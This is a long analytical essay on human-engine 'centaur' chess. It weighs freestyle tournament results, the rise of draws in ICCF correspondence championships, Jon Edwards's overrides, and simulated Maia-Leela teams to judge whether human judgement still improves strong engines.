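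Hardware could explain much of the lead in 2007–08. Each program in the engine games ran on a single processor core, while a good freestyle set-up at the time had four, and many players had a second computer. Going from one core to four was probably worth about 100 points. The engines had a longer time limit, which would make up for part of this, but the comparison still cannot separate the humans' contribution from the effect of the extra computing power.

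The judge, Rybka 3, is another difficulty. It may have favoured the choices of the many teams that had used earlier versions of Rybka. At the search depth Regan used, it also played at a strength of only about 2700, well below the players it was judging. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* defends the use of a weak judge by comparing it to a fishing net, which can show which of two waters has more particles even if most slip through. This defence is reasonable for averages over thousands of moves, but not for judging a particular override.

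Regan had already avoided the first problem in that 2013 study by using a different judge, Stockfish 4, which no team could have consulted. The study compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by unaided engines in the same years and ranks them in three ways. Freestyle players took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's first choice. In the other two rankings, which measure average error, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places. The study also includes games from correspondence championships, where players have days for each move, but Regan draws no separate conclusion about them.

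The two kinds of ranking disagree partly because centaurs reached different positions. Regan and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical player rated 3050 would match the judge's first choice in 65.0% of the freestyle positions and 59.5% of the positions from the engine games. The freestyle positions were more forcing, meaning that one move more often stood out from the rest. The centaurs would therefore have matched the judge more often even if they had been no better at choosing moves.

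Regan and colleagues interpret this as an effect of human taste. People prefer to bring a game to a crisis early, even when an engine advises them, while engines playing alone keep more options open. The humans clearly influenced the games, but a more forcing style is not necessarily stronger.

### Whether chess skill helped

The example of ZackS suggested that a centaur's human did not need to be good at chess. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this on a larger scale. They identified 112 FIDE members who had entered centaur or engine tournaments and collected their ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. The players' ratings averaged slightly above 1800, and their engines' ratings averaged 3155.

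In 4,929 ordinary games, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation in this group) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In 905 centaur games, the player's rating had no detectable effect on the chance of winning, but an extra 183 points lowered the chance of losing by about two percentage points. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in ordinary chess.

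Playing with engines made games more alike. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. Krakowski and colleagues rated moves with Stockfish 10 and found that unusually bad moves were 0.16 times as frequent in centaur games as in ordinary ones, and unusually good moves were 0.42 times as frequent. Engines had removed most of the differences that chess skill normally makes. Kasparov thought this had happened to him in León.

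Some centaurs were still consistently better than others. Krakowski and colleagues found that people's results in earlier centaur and engine tournaments helped to explain their later results. This ability was unrelated or even negatively related to ordinary chess skill. They interpret it as a new skill of working with engines.

That may be right, but a good record could also come from a fast computer. The study's controls include the time limit, the tournament format and the number of people on the team, but not hardware. A player who owned the fastest machine in one tournament probably had a fast one in the next. Entrants were also self-selected. A grandmaster who enters a freestyle tournament may have less experience with engines than an 1800-rated enthusiast who works mostly with engines, which would hide any benefit of chess skill. The study also compares centaurs only with other centaurs,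 so it cannot show that the best ones played better than their engines would have alone.

### Centaurs and unaided engines, 2014 to 2017

The best head-to-head figures come from the Freestyle Battle, held from February to April 2014. Thirty invited players competed over 29 rounds, with 90 minutes each per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, nine mostly did, and only two relied entirely on engines. Intagrand, a centaur team led by Anson Williams of England, won with 20½ points (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014).

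*The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that centaurs led unaided engines 53½–42½ after 18 rounds, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. The centaurs scored 56% of the points, which corresponds to an advantage of about 40 Elo points.

However, the centaurs had White, which moves first, in 54 of those 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. If they had played both colours equally often, those rates would give them 54%, an advantage of about 30 rating points. Two equally strong groups would produce a gap at least that big about one time in eight, so the lead is at best weak evidence that the centaurs were stronger.

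The centaurs' lead also depended on the opponent. Thirty of the 96 games were against a private engine called Cryptic, which ran on some of the most powerful machines in the tournament. The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws, but scored 58% against the other engines. One would expect this if hardware accounted for part of their lead, although Cryptic may also have been a better program.

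The Freestyle Battle came closer to a fair baseline than most tournaments, but it was still far from one. Even the unaided engines had some human help, since their owners prepared opening books for them, and several were substitutes for centaur players who were busy that evening. In a footnote to their paper, Regan and colleagues report a preliminary analysis of the event. Humans again made the games more forcing, but this time there was no sign that overall quality was higher than that of current engines alone.

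In August 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's top ten players, played four games against Stockfish. In the first two he used Rybka 3, an engine from 2008, and Stockfish won 1½–½. In the other two he had no engine but started a pawn ahead, and Stockfish won by the same score. The match mostly shows that an old engine was weaker than a new one, though people sometimes cite it as proof that human-engine teams were obsolete. If the two engines were 200 to 250 rating points apart, as lists from the time suggest, Rybka alone should have scored between 0.4 and 0.5 points in two games, compared with the 0.5 it scored with Nakamura.

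By 2017, draws were so common that tournament results could show little difference between centaurs and engines. An engine entry called Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge, which had $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. A participant in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* mentions a draw rate of 89%. At that rate, a side that won every decisive game would score only 55.5%. The same participant noted that most of the blunders were mouse slips, which were a risk of having a human on the team because centaurs had to enter their moves by hand.

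Go professionals also teamed up with an engine in May 2017, at the event in Wuzhen, China, where AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. In a game of Pair Go, Gu Li and Lian Xiao each partnered with AlphaGo and alternated moves with it. Lian Xiao's pair won by resignation. Because the partners had to alternate, neither professional could overrule AlphaGo's moves or let it choose his own. Each professional almost certainly made his side weaker than AlphaGo playing alone, but the game did not test this because both sides had a human partner.

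### What the humans did, and which parts were overrides

Centaurs mostly did things other than override the engine, and opening preparation seems to have helped them the most. Nickel concluded from the figures for each colour in 2014 that the centaurs' advantage came mainly from exploiting good openings and almost vanished without a good opening. He also recalled that centaurs in the PAL/CSS years had done better in all-play-all events than in tournaments where pairings were made at short notice.

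Unaided engines made good targets because they were predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how the 2014 runner-up prepared for an engine that had already lost a game in the French Defence, and chose a line that would give it trouble. A player's own engine may score several opening moves as nearly equal, so choosing one of them only technically overrules it. The benefit comes from knowing something about the opponent that the player's engine doesn't take into account.

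Choosing between engines differs from overriding one. When Shredder and Fritz disagreed, ZackS had no single recommendation to override, and the move they chose might have been one engine's recommendation. Later researchers have used simulated teams to study the role of choosing between engines separately.

Humans could also direct the analysis by making an engine look more deeply at a line that it would otherwise have dropped. A game from the 2014 tournament shows how this could help. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen check, but several engines scored the position after it as a draw. Günes trusted them, traded queens and drew. When Nickel later tested the position, Houdini 4 took 80 minutes to rank the check first. After Nickel entered the check and the next few obvious moves, Stockfish found the winning idea, a quiet rook sacrifice, in about half a minute.

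Günes could have won by overriding the engines, but their scores alone gave him no good reason to. He could instead have changed the engine's recommendation by directing its analysis, and then followed the new one. His opponent noticed how strong the check was while Günes was thinking, because a different engine, Komodo, was analyzing it.

Rejecting a move that the engines agree on is an override in the full sense, and well-documented cases are rare. The clearest in this record is the queen move by ZackS. Game records contain the moves but not the engines' advice, so Regan and Krakowski could not count how often centaurs overrode their engines or how often they were right to. The tournaments are therefore evidence about how well centaurs played overall, but not about whether their overrides were right often enough to break even. A team could have gained enough from its openings to offset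 a loss from its overrides.

### How long the advantage lasted

Centaurs became a popular model for the future of work. *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a profile of Regan, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen drew on Regan's research in his book *Average Is Over* (2013) to predict an economy of human-computer teams.

In a comment that avturchin (2018) reposted in *Gwern about centaurs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that this was irresponsible because engines would obviously keep improving, so the human partner was bound to become a net liability before long. Branwen wrote that the centaur era in chess had lasted barely a decade, and would have been shorter if companies had kept up serious research after Deep Blue or if the big freestyle tournaments had continued. In Go it had lasted a year at best. A champion might have helped the 2016 version of AlphaGo by spotting the kind of delusion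 that cost it a game against Lee Sedol, but humans were too far behind by the time of the Ke Jie match.

In 2017, Kasparov was still confident that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best engine. Krakowski and colleagues found that some people were consistently good at working with engines, which gives this view some support. But their data cover the whole period to 2017, so the finding doesn't show that the skill still mattered by the end.

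The record fits Branwen's dates fairly well. Centaurs probably had a real advantage in 2005–08, though nobody knows how much of it came from hardware. Their advantage in 2014 was small and uncertain, and there is no good evidence that they had one in 2017. The evidence is weaker for the stronger claim that humans had become a liability. Mouse slips and lost time do hurt centaurs, and Nickel listed both among their weaknesses in 2014. But a careful operator who accepted nearly every engine move would play almost as well as the engine alone, and with so many draws, detecting the difference would take a great many games.

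A commenter, norswap, objected that one cannot generalise from games with complete information and a limited set of moves to everything that people do. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov should then not have generalised from chess when the results suited them. This is a fair criticism of Cowen and Kasparov, but it doesn't answer the objection. If norswap is right, neither the centaurs' early wins nor their later decline is a good basis for predictions about other work.

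## Correspondence chess with engines allowed

There are few freestyle results after 2017, but humans and engines still play as teams in correspondence chess, where opponents send their moves through a server. No other competition has tested human-engine teams for as long. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) has run a world championship since 1950. Its players have used strong engines since about 2000, and ICCF (2026) requires every rated event to allow computers.

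A world championship final normally has 17 players, who all play one another at the same time, for 136 games. ICCF's *WC29/final, World Championship 29 Final* gives the usual time limit as 50 days for every ten moves. A person chooses and submits each move and may overrule the engine at any point. Mouse slips and lack of time hurt centaurs in live events, but correspondence players can run an engine for days and check a move before sending it. This makes correspondence chess a good place to look for whether human judgement still adds something to a strong engine, although the engine also gets days to correct its own mistakes.

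### The decline in decisive games

The Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA) has counted the wins and draws in the first 32 finals. In the first final, 74% of the games with surviving scores had a winner. The share was 57% in the tenth final, which began in 1978, and 46% in the sixteenth, which began in 1999. The percentages below come from CCLA's counts, except those for the 33rd final.

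| Final | Began | Decisive games | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2004 | 34 of 105 | 32% |
| 21 | 2005 | 33 of 105 | 31% |
| 22 | 2007 | 56 of 136 | 41% |
| 23 | 2007 | 50 of 136 | 37% |
| 24 | 2009 | 35 of 136 | 26% |
| 25 | 2009 | 30 of 120 | 25% |
| 26 | 2010 | 24 of 136 | 18% |
| 27 | 2011 | 16 of 136 | 12% |
| 28 | 2013 | 20 of 136 | 15% |
| 29 | 2015 | 13 of 136 | 10% |
| 30 | 2017 | 9 of 136 | 7% |
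| 31 | 2019 | 15 of 136 | 11% |
| 32 | 2020 | 17 of 136 | 13% |
| 33 | 2022 | probably 10 of 136 | 7% |

According to a post in *ELO rating*, a thread on the Lichess forum, the 33rd ICCF World Championship final had 126 draws and no decisive games. The number of draws is probably right, but a 17-player round robin has 136 games, so the post leaves out ten. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a computer chess forum, reported nine wins by 27 December 2023. Another member explained that Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, had died on 7 December. His opponents received wins in his unfinished games.

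Ten players shared the title with 8½ points out of 16. Marjan Šemrl had scored 11 to win the 24th final, according to ICCF's *WC24/final, World Championship 24 Final*. The numbers fit exactly if each of the ten got one win from an unfinished game against Dronov and drew the other 15 games, with the tenth win recorded after Uski's post. Dronov would then have drawn with the remaining six players before he died, and all 120 games not involving him would have been draws. So the post seems to be right that nobody won by playing better chess.

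The 34th final began in December 2024. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that 54% of its games had finished by late August 2026, all of them drawn. Short draws finish first, so the remaining games may be slightly more likely to have a winner. If they are all drawn too, every player will finish on the same score.

Nearly all games in the candidates' tournaments, one stage below the final, also end in draws. The Lichess post gives an interim count of 136 draws and one decisive game for the candidates' sections that began in 2024, which Tani lists as still in progress. In the thread that Uski started, Uri Blass pointed to a qualifying event where every finished game was a draw and only one game was still going. Two players were due to advance, and even a win in the last game would have left second place undecided.

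The ICCF has changed several rules related to these problems. Since January 2026, if a player dies after making at least one move and has not already lost a game on time, adjudicators decide the unfinished games from the positions on the board. Team events can use a substitute instead. If adjudicators had declared all of Dronov's games drawn under the new rule, the 33rd final would have ended in a 17-way tie.

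The usual tie-breaks compare players' results, so they cannot separate players whose results are identical. ICCF (2025) lets organisers of individual all-play-all events use a "prediction criterion" as the first tie-break, which favours the player who better predicted the opponents' moves. In one prize tournament, ICCF breaks remaining ties in favour of the player with the lowest average rating, and players still tied after that all advance. These rules can produce a winner without showing that the winner chose better moves. A player with a good engine could also use it to predict the moves of an opponent who has the same engine.

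### How Jon Edwards won the 32nd title

The American player and chess writer Jon Edwards won the 32nd final, which ran from June 2020 to October 2022, with 9 points from two wins and 14 draws. The crosstable in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) shows that three other players tied with him. The tie-break was the Sonneborn-Berger score, which adds the final scores of the opponents a player beat to half the scores of those he drew with. Edwards had 68.25 and the others each had 68.

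All four had beaten Steffen Bock, who finished last. Edwards won the championship because he had also beaten Miroslav Michalek, who scored 8 points, while the other three had each beaten a player who scored 7½.

In a second account, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards says that one of his two wins came from a clerical error, presumably an opponent submitting a move he had not intended. He doesn't say which win. We may not learn much about chess from the win over Bock either. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a post on the Chess.com forum, Bock lost 13 of the final's 17 decisive games. In *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, another forum thread, a poster ran a couple of Bock's losses through Stockfish, found the final positions even, and suspected special circumstances.

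Edwards may have become world champion without outplaying anyone in the final if Michalek made the clerical error, but if Bock made it, Edwards may have beaten Michalek through better play. Only four of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock were decisive, or about 3%.

None of this makes Edwards a weak player, since he had spent more than a decade qualifying. But he says he was very lucky in the final, and his title is weak evidence that human judgement still wins games at this level. The games he discusses in detail are better evidence of that.

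### Three games from Edwards's account

The clearest override is in Edwards's game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, which he dates to before the neural-network engines. After Black's 20th move, they reached a position covered in a well-known opening book. The book gave only 21.O-O (castling), which engines of the time also preferred. Castling led to an ending where each side had a queen and a bishop, and White had an extra pawn.

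The bishops were on opposite colours, White's on light squares and Black's on dark ones. In such endings the defender can often block the extra pawn by occupying squares the attacker's bishop can never reach. Edwards judged that Black could do this on the dark squares, making the ending a dead draw.

He instead played 21.Rb5, offering to exchange rooks. By move 25 his extra pawn was gone and each side had five, but no black pawn stood in the way of his pawn on b5. One pair of rooks stayed on the board, and the queens came off at move 31. White's king could then advance safely, and it went deep into Black's position. Cruzado Duenas resigned after White's 77th move.

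The engines had counted a useless pawn, in a kind of ending where a strong player can recognize from general principles that it is useless. This resembles a "broken leg" case, in which the human knows something specific that the machine's score leaves out. However, Edwards is the only source, and he does not report how a modern engine evaluates 21.Rb5. Black also had more than fifty moves in which to make a mistake.

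Edwards also beat Evgeny Lobanov, the reigning Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that began in 2017. On move 12 he made a bishop move that engines rejected because it seemed to lose a knight. The main line ends with a bishop sacrifice on h7, a classic attacking idea that Edwards had written a book about. The engines did not find the move even after days of analysis, but they confirmed that White was winning once he entered the position after the sacrifice. Lobanov avoided that line but still lost.

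Edwards's move was not the engines' first choice, but by the time he played it, their analysis supported the idea behind it. Edwards contributed by knowing which rejected line deserved another look. Centaurs directed their engines this way in live tournaments, but a correspondence player has weeks to do it and can prepare the move before the game starts.

In the third game, against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, Edwards tried to win by planning. He chose an opening that included a knight move on move 10 that the engines rated poorly and that led to a locked pawn structure. He wanted to force Black's a-pawn to a4 and then Black's b-pawn from b6 to b3, one square at a time. After that he planned to double his rooks on the g-file and break through on the other side of the board.

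He says that the engines could neither find nor assess this plan. He ran them for at least five days on every move, and they often gave more than ten moves the same score. Black's a-pawn reached a4 on move 29, but forcing the b-pawn to b5 took until move 71.

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if both sides make fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Edwards believed he could force the b-pawn forward again, but that it would take longer than the rule allowed. He changed plans, opened the position and drew after 119 moves.

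*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* gives that explanation. In the magazine article, Edwards says he changed plans because Black's king and queen had become awkwardly placed and a promising advance was available. Both reasons may be true, but they differ in what they imply about how close the original plan was to working. It may have been winning apart from the rule, or Black may always have had a defence, as the engines' level scores implied.

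Most of the manoeuvring did not really overrule the engines, because they scored many moves as tied. Edwards argues that a player would be foolish to accept whichever was listed first. That is reasonable, and choosing by a human plan did no visible harm, but it did not win the game.

Edwards seems undecided about how much the human still matters. In the magazine he writes that someone who understands the machine's role can overcome it. In the other article, from the same year, he says that neural-network engines have changed everything and that humans' main remaining hope may be long manoeuvres in fixed structures, like those he tried against Osipov.

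### What decides the games that are still won

Many recent wins had little to do with the quality of play. Dronov's death probably accounts for every win in the 33rd final, and Bock's collapse accounts for most of those in the 32nd. In Uski's thread, Harvey Williamson described a European championship final in which one player ran out of time in most of his games, giving many of his opponents a full point after Williamson had already drawn with him. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that losses on time also significantly distorted that event's results. When a tournament lasts several years, players have plenty of time to fall ill, get busy with work or lose interest.

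Better hardware may still help against a poorly equipped opponent, but it no longer seems to produce wins among finalists. Edwards has two servers that together evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second. He says Russian players fared badly in the correspondence Olympiad mainly because sanctions kept them from getting comparable machines, and he partly credits this for his win over Lobanov. But that game began in 2017, well before the export bans of 2022, and Osipov, a Russian, tied with Edwards on points in the 32nd final. Uski says Tansel Turgut had a machine that could run 256 threads at once in the 33rd final, where Turgut finished level with nine others.

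Opening preparation probably decided many of the wins of the 2010s. White won 60% of the decisive games in the first five finals and 76% in the 24th to 28th. This fits the importance of openings in freestyle chess, since White has more say over the opening. But it is weak evidence, because White's first-move advantage might decide a larger share of games anyway once mistakes become rare. Preparation has since stopped working well. Edwards searched his opponents' repertoires before the 32nd final and found almost nothing to exploit.

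The recent evidence on overrides is mostly of losses. The Lichess thread describes the one decisive game in the 2024 candidates' sections as decided by a blunder that lost more than a pawn, a move outside the engine's top five. Members of the thread also argued about a loss in a qualifying event. One took the game as proof that engines can still improve. Another replied that Black had recaptured a knight with the wrong piece, a mistake equivalent to losing six pawns, and that even a weak engine running in a web browser rejected the move at once. He blamed a human for doubting the engine.

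He may be right, but players can also enter the wrong recapture by accident. The game record looks the same whether the player rejected the engine's advice or clicked on the wrong piece. An obvious blunder after days of thought seems more likely to be a slip than a considered judgement, so clerical errors probably caused some losses that people attribute to overrides.

Overrides probably now lose more games than they win at the top level. Nobody has documented a clear win by override in the last two finals, whereas a large departure from the engine's choices can still lose immediately. But this judgement rests on very few games, and published accounts are a biased sample. Edwards published the overrides that worked. Players have less reason to write about an override that turned a win into a draw, and a player whose override prevented a loss may never know it.

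### What the draws can hide

Most experts believe that chess is a draw with good play, and the results of correspondence chess fit that belief. If so, moves of slightly different quality can all lead to a draw. A human who overrode the engine would usually draw whether the new move was somewhat better, slightly worse, or equal and chosen by taste. The high draw rate therefore shows that humans rarely turn their contribution into wins against other teams, but not that they contribute nothing.

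Humans might still help by preventing losses. Suppose an engine playing alone would lose 1% of its games at this level and draw the rest, and a careful human partner would prevent half of those losses. The human would add 0.0025 points per game. A single championship could not detect that difference, because for it to be twice its standard error, engines alone and human-engine teams would each have to play about 2,400 games, or 150 entrants of each kind playing a full schedule of 16 games.

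Correspondence chess also lacks an engine-only baseline. Both sides are human-engine teams, as in the first advanced chess matches, so even a decisive game cannot show what either human added. One member of the Lichess thread argues that a human is essential in the opening, where engines cannot calculate far enough ahead, and points out that lower-level events still have winners. But the losers in those events might have interfered more with their engines or used worse machines.

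Separating these explanations would require some entrants to play the engine's first choice on every move, with the same engine, hardware and thinking time as the human-engine teams. This would not be hard to arrange, because it only requires a person willing to register and copy the moves. Both sides have in effect proposed a version of this test. Edwards says it is a fantasy that anyone running Stockfish on a laptop could draw with correspondence players, and challenges those who believe it to prove it. A sceptic in the Lichess thread expects that three minutes of Stockfish per move would draw every game, but knows nobody who could be bothered to try.

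Even then, nearly all the games would probably be draws. Engine tournaments have the same problem. According to the thread, their organisers start games from openings that give one side an advantage close to the border between a draw and a win, and each opponent plays both sides. An engine that wins with the advantage and draws without it has probably played the position better. Matches between human-engine teams and unaided engines could use the same format, which would make a small human contribution much more likely to affect the score.

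## Simulated teams and limited interventions

If a human partner adds only a few thousandths of a point per game, a fair test of the effect would need thousands of games, more than any championship has. Simulated teams can play that many if a program takes the human's place. Researchers usually use Maia, a family of neural networks that McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained to predict human moves.

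Maia has roughly the same design as AlphaZero, but it learns to predict human moves from games on the website Lichess instead of learning by playing itself. There are nine Maia networks, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was trained on 12 million games. On games it had not seen, each network predicted moves most accurately for players rated near its own band. Accuracy ranged from 46% to 53%, compared with at most 46% for Leela and 41% for Stockfish.

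Maia chooses its moves without search. Adding even a small tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because the search found good moves that the players had missed.

An accuracy of about 50% is good, since a typical position has more than 30 legal moves and two players of equal rating often choose differently. But Maia doesn't copy any one person, and it is probably steadier than the players it imitates, because it always plays the move it rates most likely, which filters out many one-off mistakes. *Maia-2* (Tang et al., 2024) later replaced the separate networks with a single model that covers all skill levels.

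### Choosing between Maia and Leela

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) used Maia to rebuild a simple version of the freestyle teams. Maia (the 1900 version) and a Leela network each propose a move, and if the moves differ, a third program, the manager, picks one. The manager therefore does one part of a centaur's job, deciding which move to trust, and Maia does another, assessing the position.

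Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one with each colour from 500 opening positions. In the first experiment, the partners were nearly equal. Leela played without search, using a network about as strong as Maia, so neither partner was superhuman. Shoresh and Loewenstein tried several managers:

| Player or manager | Points per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
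| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.4775 |
| Expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Manager trained by reinforcement learning | 0.5435 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

Choosing at random gave a score between those of the two partners, so variety alone did not help. The two practical managers, the expert and the trained one, both achieved synergy. The trained manager's team scored 0.144 points per game more than Maia alone, or about 100 Elo points.

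The expert manager was a newer version of Stockfish that scored both proposals and chose the better one. Letting it search more deeply helped the team only a little. At its greatest depth, it would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, but its team never scored above 0.501.

Part of the reason is that even a perfect judge can't do much with two bad proposals. Shoresh and Loewenstein also blame a "curse of knowledge", in which the expert scores each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, so it may choose a line that an expert would win but that Maia and Leela will soon misplay.

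The trained manager learned only from results. Whenever the partners disagreed in a training game, Shoresh and Loewenstein played out the rest of the game from each proposal, with the current manager settling later disagreements. They then trained the next manager to favour the partner whose move had led to the better result.

This manager saw the board but not the two proposed moves, so it had to judge which partner was more reliable in that kind of position. The result suggests that a program can learn this skill. A human could help a team in the same way without understanding either partner's move.

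The evidence that the skill is worth more than expertise is weaker. Shoresh and Loewenstein report that the trained manager beat the expert by 2.95 standard errors, but that figure matches a comparison with the shallowest expert. The trained manager's lead over the best expert is only about two standard errors. It had also trained with these two partners against this opponent, so some of its lead may come from having learned to play that opponent.

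It is also hard to tell what the manager had learned. Its network attended more to pieces under attack than to other pieces, although nobody had taught it how pieces move. It did not attend especially to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's preferred moves. This suggests that it evaluated positions rather than implicitly predicting the proposals, though attention is only indirect evidence of how a network produces its output.

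Shoresh and Loewenstein then looked for patterns that a chess player would recognise. The team was ahead by an average of 5.5 points of material (slightly more than a rook) when the manager chose Maia, and by about one point (a pawn) when it chose Leela. But the two sets of positions overlapped heavily on this and every other feature the researchers tested. A manager that used a weighted sum of the features always chose the same partner. A deep network given the same features achieved synergy, with a score of 0.47, so the features contain useful information, but only in complicated combinations.

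In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko found that computers were better at tactical problems and people at positional ones, especially those about pawn structure. A human manager could have turned that into a rule, but Shoresh and Loewenstein found no such rule for Maia and Leela.

### Unequal teams

The near-equal team resembles the centaurs of 2005 more than those of today. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore repeated the experiment with three successively stronger Leela networks and kept Maia the same. They also strengthened the opponent each time so that Leela alone would score about half the points.

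In the least unequal of these teams, both practical managers still did better than Leela alone. The expert now did better than the trained manager, whose gain was only about two standard errors. In the two more unequal teams, neither manager achieved synergy.

This result is the first direct measurement in the record that supports Ciancarini and Pareschi's argument that overrides get less useful as the engine's lead grows. It also fits the disagreement calculation, in which the weaker partner is right in a smaller share of disagreements as the stronger one improves.

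The expert manager failed even though it was stronger than either partner, so a team with access to such an expert would do better to let it play alone. In a real centaur, the human who decides is normally the weaker partner. If a much stronger manager cannot benefit from Maia's suggestions, a player of Maia's strength probably can't either.

The protocol may have put the expert at a slight disadvantage. When the expert scored the two moves as equal, the team chose between them at random. In an unequal team, it would be safer to choose Leela's move, because Leela is more likely to follow it with a good move. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test this rule, which would probably have reduced losses more than it created gains.

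None of these teams included a modern engine at full strength, since even the strongest Leela network played without search. The gap between a person and today's Stockfish is probably wider than the gap within any of these teams, which makes synergy through this kind of choice even less likely.

### Why nobody can use the oracle

The oracle achieved synergy even in the most unequal teams. Shoresh and Loewenstein conclude that human-like judgement could still add a lot to a vastly superior machine, but their conclusion depends on what the oracle knows.

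A full oracle would know how both partners and the opponent would move in every position, work through all possible games, and choose the proposal that led to the best result. That would take too much computation, so Shoresh and Loewenstein used an approximation. At each disagreement, their oracle plays out one game from each proposal, with the stronger partner making all the team's later moves against an exact copy of the opponent. It then returns to the real game and picks the proposal that led to the better result.

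No human overseer has this ability. A person can run an engine on both moves, but the engine assumes good play by the opponent, so it cannot predict what this opponent will do. The oracle can in effect play the game ahead and take back a move that fails. If the programs always play the same move in the same position, the oracle needs only one trial that ends in a win, because it can then make the same choices in the real game.

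Repeated attempts raise the score even without any judgement. A player with a 40% chance of winning each attempt would win 64% of the time by keeping the better of two results, and 78% by keeping the best of three. The oracle gets another pair of attempts at every disagreement, so its score of 0.799 is a poor estimate of how much good advice Maia was giving. Some of Maia's apparently good moves may have been ordinary ones that happened to lead this particular opponent into a mistake.

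*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) gives some idea of how much hindsight improves results. In its experiments, a helper, Stockfish at its highest rated setting, chose a few moves for a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 1500, which was playing White against an equal opponent. One well-timed move by the helper raised White's average score from 0.515 to 0.705. When the helper could also see how the game would end if it waited for its next opportunity, and keep the better of the two results, the average rose by nearly 0.04 points more, to 0.743.

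In the same experiments, the benefit depended heavily on timing. Two well-timed moves raised the score to 0.822, while five at random moments raised it only to 0.585, and one at a random moment made practically no difference. Each score is an average over a million games, so chance hardly affects it.

Similarly, the oracle rarely took the weaker partner's move, and Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a few decisions accounted for most of the gain. In Keren's games, the helper could recognise the important moments because it was nearly 1,700 points stronger than the player it was helping. A human overseeing an engine has to recognise the engine's rare important mistakes despite being the weaker player.

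### What Maia leaves out

In Shoresh and Loewenstein's team, Maia proposes a move independently of Leela, and the manager can only choose between their two proposals. Maia cannot reconsider after seeing Leela's move, ask what Leela expects next, or take longer over a difficult position. People in real centaur teams could do all of these things, and could also direct the engine's search.

Maia also learns nothing from one game to the next. A person who has worked with an engine for years may know which positions it misjudges. In the simulation, only the trained manager has this kind of knowledge, which it gained from more repeated endings than any human could play. The manager was trained for one pair of partners and one opponent, and Shoresh and Loewenstein left open whether a single manager could learn to work with new ones.

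Because of these omissions, simulated teams could understate what a person contributes, but the simulation also leaves out human failings. Maia doesn't run out of time, click on the wrong square or keep its own move after seeing a better one. The clinicians in the medical studies often rejected correct advice, and a Maia-Leela team has no equivalent unless the manager makes the same mistake.

Shoresh and Loewenstein checked that Maia still plays like a person in the positions that team games produce. In 10,000 disagreements with Leela, Maia proposed more captures, checks and castling moves, which fits known human habits. It moved pieces backwards at least as often as Leela, although human players often overlook such moves. Maia is therefore a fair imitation of a person's first idea. The failure of the unequal teams is good evidence that choosing between a weaker player's first idea and a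 strong engine's move stops helping, but it doesn't rule out other ways a human might help.

### How a move's value depends on who plays on

The expert manager's curse of knowledge arises because the value of a move in a game depends on who makes the moves that follow.

Suppose a player can choose between two moves. The first wins by force, but only if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, and any mistake loses. The second leads to a position from which the player will score 0.7 on average. An engine gives the first move a value of 1. A player who finds each difficult move 80% of the time will find all five only 33% of the time, so for that player the first move is worth 0.33 and the second is better.

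*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) expresses this with two value functions. $V^{*}(s)$ is the expected result from position $s$ if the player always makes the best move, and $V^{H}(s)$ is the expected result if the human plays as usual. $Q^{H}(s,a)$ is the expected result if the human makes move $a$ now and chooses all later moves unaided. In the example, the first move has a value of 1 under best play but a $Q^{H}$ of only 0.33.

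Keren found that this difference can be large in practice. The study took positions at move 30 in which White's expected score was 0.75, according to Stockfish evaluations that Keren had adjusted to fit the results of engine games. From such positions, the engine limited to a rating of 1500 scored 0.81, while people rated about 1500 on Lichess scored 0.64. Keren therefore estimates that one well-timed engine move would raise a human's score to about 0.63, compared with the 0.705 that the limited engine achieved.

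Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimates how likely players are to follow an engine's main line. If the best move is better than the second-best by a gap $\Delta$, in hundredths of a pawn, the model gives the chance of finding it as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

where $\Delta_0$ is the size of difference that the player can just about detect. Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. If the gap is half a pawn at every step, a beginner has a 62% chance of finding each move and an expert has a chance of more than 99%. Over eight half-moves (four by each side), the beginner's chance of predicting the whole line is about 2% and the expert's is about 95%.

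Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations are often of limited practical use to anyone below expert level. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because when two moves are equally good, it gives the player a 50% chance of finding the "best" one, although choosing the other does no harm. Players can leave the engine's line many times and still keep the advantage.

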